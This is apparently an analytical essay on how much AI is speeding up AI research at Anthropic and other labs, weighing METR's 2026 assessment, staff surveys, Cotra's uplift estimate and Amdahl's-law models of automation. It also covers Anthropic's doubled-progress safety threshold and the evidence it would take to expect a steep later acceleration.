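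The trial is a poor guide to today's AI, because the developers used models from the time of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. According to Kwa, another randomized comparison with unassisted work wasn't possible because AI now helps developers so much that they prefer to use it. METR avoided this problem in its November 2026 experiment by giving every participant an AI model, so we can't tell from the speedup of 1.8 how much AI helps compared with no AI.

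Between February and April 2026, METR also surveyed 349 technical workers, including 71 researchers and 87 software engineers. The median respondent said AI made their tasks 3 times as fast. METR asked in three different ways how much more valuable AI made their work, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR had expected the speed figure to be higher than the value figures, because people also use AI for low-value extra tasks.

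Even the answers about value may be too high. METR's own staff, who know about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could see the finished work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

Anthropic has used similar surveys to judge how far AI has automated its research. METR (2026) reviewed the company's February 2026 risk report and considered the staff survey weak evidence because of its small sample, framing and coarse answer options. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

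In a larger poll in March, the median estimate among Anthropic's staff was that AI made them four times as productive. Redwood Research thought it very unlikely that AI helped as much as having every employee work four times as fast would. In April, Anthropic wrote that AI was "well short" of doubling the overall pace of its progress. The researcher uplift could still be large, because on Redwood Research's constants even a fourfold uplift makes AI progress only about 1.75 times faster.

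### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Later in 2026, Anthropic let METR examine its internal data. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR reviewed benchmark results, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, and held about 15 interviews. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it free use of their models.

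METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, those with clear instructions and easily graded results. The team members did not all agree, and METR would not have been surprised by a speedup closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025.

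| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | about 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 plausible |
| Index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Index, other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Index, with models from all developers | 1.4 times |

Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that the interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only uncertainty about each model's score, not the choice of models or how the index converts benchmark results into a scale.

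The scale matters because capability has no natural unit. Suppose three models released six months apart solve 60%, 75% and 90% of a set of tasks. Progress looks steady if we count tasks, but if the last tasks are far harder than the ones before, the second step was larger than the first and progress sped up. METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how difficulty is assumed to be distributed, and METR found that most of these alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well.

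METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make its recent acceleration look larger than it was. Or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, in which case 1.9 is the better estimate for Anthropic.

The result also depends on the baseline. METR notes that Anthropic may have progressed unusually slowly before late 2025, which would make its later pace look faster.

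### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. It thinks other factors played a larger part in late 2025. Anthropic's researchers disagreed with each other about the causes. One told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to code and now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

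Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that Anthropic may instead have simply trained a much larger model in the case of Claude Mythos Preview, whose scores jumped well above the earlier trend. If unusually heavy spending on compute caused the jump, progress could soon slow again. But METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, and Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) also reports this. The scores of newer, unreleased models also made a lasting change look more likely than a single jump.

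METR's 80% also gives a rough progress multiplier. If the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI caused 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.2, so the multiplier is 2/1.2, or about 1.7. It could be somewhat higher, because AI already helped researchers a little during the earlier period.

Outsiders cannot check most of this reasoning because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said it made the redactions to keep other developers from using the information to go faster. METR regretted that readers have to rely so heavily on its judgment. Even the full evidence might not settle the matter, since METR says much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

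Anthropic's estimates of the speedup had been close to two for some months. In August, it told the public that AI made its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled the pace. Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic had become less confident about this because its most concrete tests no longer captured further improvements. According to Brinsa, the private version of the same document put the central estimate just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its leading indicators.

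Anthropic's safety policy uses a factor of two as a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". The policy compares current progress with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and it requires that AI plausibly caused the increase. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had crossed it. But METR compared recent progress with the average over 19 months. If Anthropic sustained a faster rate for part of that time, the policy's comparison would give a smaller speedup.

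Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 for 2026.

### Clear tasks and open-ended ones

Research also includes work that nobody can grade quickly, so faster progress on well-specified tasks may overstate how much AI is speeding up research overall. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) describes METR's November 2026 update, which tested public models on both kinds of work. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the length of tasks models can complete is still growing exponentially, but that models remain weaker at tasks that need judgment.

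In one test, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff considered none of them useful. In another test, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. One likely reason for these results is that developers train models by rewarding successful attempts, which works best when a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. But nobody can quickly check whether a new research direction was a good choice.

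AI laboratories have to design evaluations, so these results are evidence about the human-only share. If models produce nothing useful at such a task, people still have to do all of it, however fast the models become at coding. The capability index could start rising twice as fast while this work stayed as slow as before.

### Cotra's estimate of researcher uplift

Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, argues in three steps that a doubled pace implies a far larger effect on researchers.

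The first converts the speedup in overall progress into a speedup in software progress. Models improve because laboratories use more training compute and better algorithms. If training compute grows no faster than before, software progress has to more than double its pace for overall progress to double. It would have to be 2.5 times as fast if software had supplied two thirds of earlier progress, and three times as fast if it had supplied half. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and AI's part in it.

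The second step converts the speedup in software progress into an uplift in research labour. Cotra assumes that research labour and compute for experiments matter equally, so with compute unchanged, the pace of software progress rises with the square root of labour. A twofold to threefold speedup therefore requires a fourfold to ninefold uplift in labour.

The third step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. A laboratory that moves faster uses up the easy improvements sooner, while its staff grows at about the old rate. Suppose the research needed for each further improvement doubles every year, and growth in staff and chips normally just keeps up. If AI has put the laboratory six months ahead of where it would otherwise be, its next improvements require about 1.4 times as much research as its staff and chips can do at the normal pace. Under equal weights, researchers have to be twice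 as productive to offset this, which would raise the required uplift from five to ten. Cotra does not derive an exact figure, but suggests about ten and says that substantially more or less is plausible.

The second step is very sensitive to the weight of labour. For software to improve 2.5 times as fast, the uplift has to be about 6 if the weights are equal, 3.7 if labour's exponent is 0.7, and 21 if it is 0.3. Redwood Research considers exponents from 0.3 to 0.7 plausible.

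The estimate also depends on how much of the acceleration comes from AI. With a progress multiplier of 1.7 instead of 2, the first two steps give an uplift of about 4 to 5.5. If Anthropic's pace rose only 1.3-fold, an uplift of about two would be enough. Researcher uplift is larger than the progress multiplier in every case, but the estimate of ten could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more.

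Cotra notes that a tenfold speedup is close to what Anthropic's staff report. In October 2026, they said the most capable internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. They answered by emoji vote in informal Slack polls, and METR treated the results as very loose evidence.

The agreement between 10 and 12 is less impressive than it looks, because Anthropic's staff may well be reporting speed rather than value. In METR's survey, the median answer for speed was 1.5 to 2.1 times the medians for value. If Anthropic's staff overstate their gains by a similar ratio, their 12 would correspond to a value of about 6 to 8.

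Kwa's estimate of 2.5 is much lower than any of these figures, but it covers only coding agents in the second quarter of 2026. In Kwa's simplest model, making everything besides coding 1.3 times as fast increases the uplift from 2.83 to 3.22. Better AI models since that quarter may explain some of the remaining gap.

### Evidence against a large acceleration

Google reached a different conclusion from METR. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, though it finds that AI is automating some components of the work, with people still involved.

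Under Amdahl's law, those two findings are consistent. Suppose AI writes three quarters of a laboratory's code, and coding used to take half of its researchers' time. Even if the AI's code needed no checking, the automated share would be at most 0.375 and the researcher uplift at most 1.6. With Redwood Research's constants, AI progress would be only about 1.2 times as fast, a speedup that is easy to miss.

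Google and METR may both be right about the companies they examined. Anthropic's models could be more useful for research, or its staff could have reorganised their work around the models sooner. The two assessments may also use different standards, because an "end-to-end" acceleration has to get past every bottleneck in the process, while METR's figure covers only improvement on well-specified tasks.

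In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), the futurist and science fiction author Ramez Naam accepts that AI already helps to improve itself and expects very rapid progress. But he calculates that this feedback loop would have to be about 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself.

Naam argues that real research is harder than benchmarks, so impressive scores bring sharply diminishing gains in practice. Naam adds that progress keeps getting harder and that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources, so laboratories may need better AI just to avoid slowing down.

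Naam also argued in September that the data showed no runaway acceleration. METR's assessment, published less than six weeks later, weakens that argument but doesn't refute it, because a doubled pace is still far from a runaway one. Mowshowitz notes that, from public models alone, one could still argue that progress jumped once at Mythos and otherwise continued at the same rate. The scores of Anthropic's unreleased models, which Naam could not have seen, are hard to reconcile with that account.

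The rest of Naam's case is compatible with METR's figures and resembles Cotra's third step. If researchers are ten times as productive and progress is only twice as fast, limited compute and harder problems offset most of the gain. Naam and Cotra differ mainly over how much improvements in AI will further increase researcher uplift.

Naam's estimate is also far from Tadepalli's. On a scale where a loop of strength 1 just sustains itself, Naam puts the current loop at 0.1 to 0.2, while Tadepalli's central estimate for the efficiency return is 1.07. The two models may measure strength differently, but the gap is too wide to treat either figure as settled. Naam acknowledges that the estimate could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress, and calls for better data.

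### Does the measured pace fit Amdahl's curve?

By Anthropic's automation index, Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026. If AI did that 26% instantly and gave no other help, researcher uplift under the strict form of Amdahl's law would be 1/(1 − 0.26), or about 1.35. AI progress would then be about 1.1 times as fast, well below the 1.7 times implied by METR's central estimates.

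The calculation can also start from the measured pace. The next table does this for several of METR's figures, assuming that AI caused 80% of the acceleration in each case and using Redwood Research's constants to find the uplift. The last column gives the share of the old working hours that AI must have saved under the strict law. The table leaves out Cotra's allowance for ideas getting harder to find, and including it would raise the figures in the last two columns.

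| Pace compared with the earlier period | Progress multiplier | Researcher uplift | Old hours saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 41% |
| 1.4 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 49% |
| 2 | 1.7 | 3.5 | 72% |
| 3 | 2.1 | 6.1 | 84% |

Even the lowest pace requires AI to have saved more than 26% of the hours the work used to take. The AI-led share is therefore too small to explain METR's results under a strict reading of Amdahl's law, unless AI caused much less of the acceleration than METR thinks.

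Most of the difference probably comes from work that AI speeds up without leading. According to the index, AI leads or collaborates on more than 90% of the work. If the remaining 10% goes at its old speed and people get through AI-led work ten times as fast as before, the uplift depends mostly on how much AI speeds up the 64% where it collaborates.

| How AI helps | Uplift under the strict law | Uplift at σ = 0.5 |
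|---|---|---|
| AI-led work becomes instant, no other help | 1.35 | 1.8 |
| AI-led work 10 times as fast, collaborative work twice as fast | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| AI-led work 10 times as fast, collaborative work 4 times as fast | 3.5 | 4.0 |

Partial assistance raises the uplift more than substitution between tasks does. Doubling the speed of collaborative work raises it from 1.35 to 2.2 under the strict Amdahl's law, even though the AI-led work is no longer instant. Allowing for substitution at σ = 0.5 adds only another 0.3, because AI helps with nearly all the tasks.

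The strict form of Amdahl's law matches METR's central estimate if collaborative work goes about four times as fast. That speedup is somewhat above the median of three that people reported in METR's survey, and such reports tend to be too high. But the index appears to weight tasks by how staff spend their time now. If it does, the tasks that AI has sped up used to take a larger share of working time, and collaborative work would only need to go about 1.3 times as fast to match the estimate.

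A tenfold uplift is harder to reconcile with the strict form of Amdahl's law. If 10% of the old work still goes at its old speed, the uplift can reach ten only if everything else takes no time. Cotra's figure can therefore hold only if AI also helps with that 10%, tasks can partly replace each other, or the old shares of work differ a good deal from the present ones.

The timing is further evidence that the AI-led share is a poor measure of the automated share. Anthropic's scores on its capability index have risen faster since October 2025, but Claude led less than 1% of the work as late as February 2026, a share for which the strict law gives a speedup of only about 1.01. Hiring and other causes may explain some of the early acceleration. But Anthropic's contributors were already merging 2.5 times as much code per person in the last quarter of 2025, when people still directed nearly all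 the work. So far, AI has probably contributed mostly by helping people work faster, and much less by doing research without them.

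## How much does a modest speedup tell us about later acceleration?

A laboratory whose researchers get twice as much done with AI might eventually reach a hundredfold speedup, or it might never get past tenfold. Under the strict form of Amdahl's law, the early part of the curve looks almost the same in both cases, so a modest speedup is weak evidence about whether a large one will follow.

We can make the argument precise by comparing two hypotheses. In the first, AI takes over half of the remaining human work in every period, indefinitely. In the second, AI takes over most of the work just as quickly, but people permanently keep 10% of the original work. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second. Multiplying the old odds of the first hypothesis against the second by this ratio gives the new odds.

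The table shows the ratio when a laboratory measures exactly the uplift that the first hypothesis predicts. Such measurements are imprecise, so the calculation assumes that errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with about two thirds of measurements within a factor of 1.5 of the truth. The last column assumes the reader initially thought the two hypotheses equally likely.

| Automated share under the first hypothesis | Uplift if human work keeps shrinking | Uplift if 10% persists | Likelihood ratio | New probability that it keeps shrinking |
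|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1.8 | 1.03 | 51% |
| 75% | 4 | 3.1 | 1.2 | 55% |
| 88% | 8 | 4.7 | 2.4 | 70% |
| 94% | 16 | 6.4 | 13 | 93% |

At the halfway point, the measurement is almost worthless for choosing between the hypotheses. They separate clearly only at around 90% automation.

Even these ratios overstate how much a modest speedup tells us, because they assume we know how fast AI takes over the work it can do. A laboratory with an uplift of 3.1 and some work that AI can never automate looks the same as one that has no such work but automates a little more slowly. The two hypotheses predict exactly the same speed at any given automated share below 90%.

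A modest speedup is much better evidence against a large residue than against a small one. Under the strict form of Amdahl's law, a speedup of S means that the residue, the share of the original work that people still do at the old speed, is at most 1/S. A speedup of 2 therefore rules out a residue above 50%, and a speedup of 3.5 rules out one above 29%. A speedup of 3.5 would contradict the view that AI will never do the last third of research, but it would be compatible with the same view about the last tenth.

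Also, even if the argument is right, low speeds must be at least slightly informative if high speeds would be. Redwood Research doubted that AI had made Anthropic's staff four times as productive, but said it would radically shorten its forecasts if it believed this. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of an early intelligence explosion at 30%, and would raise it to 60% on learning of a fourfold uplift. If the forecaster saw a 10% chance of learning that, then learning that there was no such uplift must lower the estimate to about 27%. The drop is small because the forecaster already thought that result was likely.

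### What a given speed implies about the automated share

If Amdahl's law holds strictly and AI does its tasks instantly, the automated share of research is f = 1 − 1/S, where S is the overall speedup. Plausible estimates of S imply a wide range of automated shares, and the range is wider still if AI takes time to do its tasks or if tasks can partly replace each other.

| Researcher uplift | Automated share, instant AI | Automated share, AI ten times as fast | Automated share, instant AI and σ = 0.5 |
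|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 23% | 26% | 12% |
| 2 | 50% | 56% | 29% |
| 3 | 67% | 74% | 42% |

An uplift of 2 is possible even if the automated share is zero. If AI helped people do every task twice as fast but did none of them alone, research would go twice as fast. Much of the speedup at Anthropic probably comes from this kind of help.

How much this uncertainty matters for forecasts depends on how automation progresses. Going from 23% to 67% automation would take 4.4 years at a laboratory that automates ten percentage points a year. If the human-only share instead shrinks as quickly as Tadepalli's conversion from time horizons implies, with horizons doubling every 131 days, the same change would take about four months on the central estimate and ten on the slowest. A forecaster who confused the two shares would then get the date wrong by less than a year, so the rate at which human work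 shrinks would matter more than how much of it is left today.

### What would count against the argument

An argument that explains slow progress as the flat part of the curve can excuse any disappointing result. If research speeds up a lot, its supporters can say the steep part has begun, and if it doesn't, they can say the steep part is still to come. The argument is worth taking seriously only if some results would count against it, and at least three would:

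- The human-only share stops shrinking while AI models continue to improve.
- Time horizons keep rising but people do as much of the research as before.
- AI takes over more of the work but researcher uplift stays where it was.

If AI can never do some of the work, that would show up sooner in individual tasks than in the total. Suppose a project used to take 100 hours, and one hypothesis says AI will never do ten of them. After two periods, people would still spend ten hours on that work if the hypothesis is right, but only 2.5 if the human-only share is shrinking evenly across all tasks. That is a fourfold difference, whereas the overall speeds differ by a factor of only 1.3. However, it is hard to know in advance which ten hours to watch.

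Tadepalli's slowest estimate gives a usable standard for the second result. By that estimate, two doublings of the time horizon should cut the remaining human work by about half. If that work fell by only a tenth, the horizon would be measuring something that research doesn't much depend on. METR would need longer test tasks to check this.

The third result would count against Amdahl's law itself, which predicts that uplift rises from 2 to 4 as the automated share rises from 50% to 75%. If uplift stayed at 2, either people would not be putting their saved time into the remaining tasks, or AI would be doing the automated tasks badly. In either case, we would have little reason to expect uplift to climb steeply as automation nears 100%.

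Supporters could find excuses for all three. A single missing skill can hold up a block of work for years before AI learns it. Long test tasks may be tidier than real work. A laboratory may have too little AI labour to use what its AI can do. That last excuse would be weak for Anthropic, whose agents spend most of their time waiting for people. To prevent such excuses, forecasters have to state beforehand how large a change they expect and by when.

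Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI forecasting, who extrapolated Anthropic's data on how much of its research AI does. On that trend, Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. If Claude's share levelled off at half through 2027 despite much better models, anyone who relied on the trend should become less confident that AI will automate the last tasks.

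### Why easy substitution weakens the excuse

If tasks can partly replace each other, it is much harder to attribute slow early progress to the shape of the curve. At σ = 0.5, a laboratory that had automated half its research could reach an uplift of four. If it saw only 1.3, either its AI labour would be scarce or it would have automated less than it thought.

Substitution also makes speed a better guide to the residue, because it widens the gap between the speeds the two hypotheses predict. With σ = 0.5 and the same measurement error, the likelihood ratio rises from 1.2 to 2.3 at 75% automation, and from 2.4 to about 31 at 88%.

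People on both sides have to use the same σ to explain a slow start and to predict later acceleration. Someone who explains the slow start by saying that more coding can't make up for a lack of judgment has to accept that the uplift would later be capped at 10x if 10% of the work remained unautomated. If σ is 0.5, the cap rises to 100x, but the slow start needs another explanation. One explanation is that AI currently gives partial help with nearly every task, and help spread that evenly produces only a modest uplift whatever σ is.

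### Forecasts for 2026 and the results

The argument applies to modest speedups, but the speedup measured in 2026 may no longer be modest. Ryan Greenblatt expected a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, and METR then estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration either. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had estimated a factor of at least 1.5 in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5.

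The fairest comparison counts only the acceleration that METR attributes to AI, a factor of about 1.7, which is still above Greenblatt's range. With Redwood Research's constants, Greenblatt's forecast implies that AI saves between 31% and 49% of the old research hours, and METR's estimate implies 72%. But METR would not have been surprised if the pace had risen only 1.3-fold. With AI responsible for 80% of that, its contribution would be about 1.2, and Greenblatt's forecast would have been right.

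Forecasts of AI's abilities have also been too low. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* describes a prediction that the longest time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026, with an 80% chance of staying below 40 hours. The best model at the time had a horizon of about five hours. Two and a half months after that model's release, its successor reached about 12 hours.

In METR's survey of technical workers, the median respondent estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and predicted 2.5 times for March 2027. If we treat these answers as researcher uplift under the strict law, the human-only share fell from 77% to 50% in the first year. The same proportional fall in the second year would give an uplift of 3.1, and the same fall in percentage points would give 4.3. Both are higher than the predicted 2.5,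 so on this reading respondents expected automation to slow down. METR has reasons to think respondents overstate AI's value, so the change between surveys will be more informative than the level.

Even a much higher uplift than Greenblatt expected does little to settle whether a small residue will remain. An uplift of 3.5, which fits METR's central estimates, gives a likelihood ratio of only about 1.2 between the two hypotheses. Cotra's estimate of ten is more informative because it equals the limit that a 10% residue would set. With errors of a factor of 1.5, an uplift of ten gives a ratio of about 3.5 in favour of continued shrinking. But the estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two, which reduces the ratio to about 1.5.

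Greenblatt's forecasting error is stronger evidence about timing. A forecaster who expected AI by now to save 40% of the hours the work used to take, and finds that it saves 72%, should expect the later stages sooner. This is true whether those stages end in full automation or leave some work permanently to humans.

### METR's objection to waiting for full automation

A flat early curve can also lead people to make the opposite mistake of thinking that nothing important happens until research is fully automated. Anthropic relied on similar reasoning in its February 2026 risk report, arguing that the risk from automated research was very low because its model Claude Opus 4.6 was not close to fully automating research.

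METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* offers a counterexample, in which AI does all the engineering, runs the experiments and analyses the results, while people still choose the overall direction. In the earlier hypothetical 100-hour project, choosing ideas and deciding what to do next took 20 hours. If AI did the other 80 hours of work instantly, researcher uplift would be fivefold under the strict form of Amdahl's law. With Redwood Research's constants, AI progress would be about 1.95 times as fast, even though people would still need to do a fifth of the original work.

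Anthropic's evidence could not rule this out. Its main source was the staff survey, in which 16 employees judged whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest probability they could choose was "less than 50%", so an employee who thought the chance was 1% and one who thought it was 45% would have given the same answer. Five people at first gave higher answers. After talking to them, Anthropic reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, but METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no.

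METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of use without any credible report that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. It also asked Anthropic for metrics that would give earlier warning, such as the efficiency of the company's algorithms over time and its spending on each input to research.

### Anthropic's threshold of doubled progress

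The threshold of doubled progress in Anthropic's policy doesn't require full automation, and either an observed or an expected doubling counts. According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, it must also seem likely that continuing the trend would produce even greater acceleration.

Anthropic (2026) explains that the first wording of the threshold could mean doubling either AI progress or researchers' productivity, and that an April revision settled on progress. Under Amdahl's law, researchers become twice as productive at 50% automation, but with Redwood Research's constants, AI alone would double progress only at about 81% automation. Plausible weights for research labour put that point between 73% and 95%.

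A threshold based on observed speed therefore gives a late warning. A laboratory that automates ten percentage points of its work a year would reach 81% less than two years before full automation, but it would reach 50% five years before. At σ = 0.5, progress would double at about 57% automation, more than four years before full automation.

The delay in measuring speed makes the warning come even later. By the time new models show that progress has accelerated, the research behind them is finished. Anthropic warned investors in October that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. A week later it added that this had happened before.

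The August risk report shows how hard it is to judge whether models have crossed the threshold. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. METR thought those models might have crossed the threshold, but Zinner reports that most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. No available measurement can distinguish METR's figure of 1.97 from 2.

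On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. The day before, it had written, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the first is about the company's direction and the second is about one model. Acting on expectations is sensible when measurements lag, but it makes the decision harder to check. Anthropic has not said which future models it means or how much acceleration it expects from them.

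### Signs based on speed and signs based on tasks

Speed is a useful warning sign because it reflects every bottleneck, even those nobody has thought of. But it can rise for reasons unrelated to automated research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared how well steady and accelerating curves predicted data not used to fit them. Three of four measures of AI capability showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. A new training method can produce such an acceleration even if people do all the research.

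A total can also accelerate when none of its parts do. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies had grown 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. The combined growth rate rose largely because Anthropic made up a growing share of the total.

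Evidence about the remaining tasks can come earlier than evidence from research speed. If all of the remaining work depends on one missing skill, the speed of research gives no warning before AI learns it, but tests of that skill might. Such tests would also help with what the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the "evidence dilemma". Governments may lock in ineffective measures if they act too early, or leave society unprotected if they wait for conclusive data. On a curve that is flat and then steep, conclusive data on speed would arrive close to full automation.

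Task-based signs are also limited, because tests saturate. This happens when models do so well on a test that better ones can't score much higher. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on that report, notes that Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less conviction, because its best task-based tests had saturated. Saturated tests show that AI has mastered the tasks in them, but not whether it can do the tasks that people still do.

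Better tests would concentrate on the tasks that only humans can still do. METR's test of whether models can design new evaluations, which they have so far failed, could be one such test. If a later model designed good evaluations, that would be evidence that the human-only share of research was shrinking, even if the laboratory's overall speed had not yet changed. Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration at Anthropic. This kind of evidence would help most, but Anthropic redacted the analysis.
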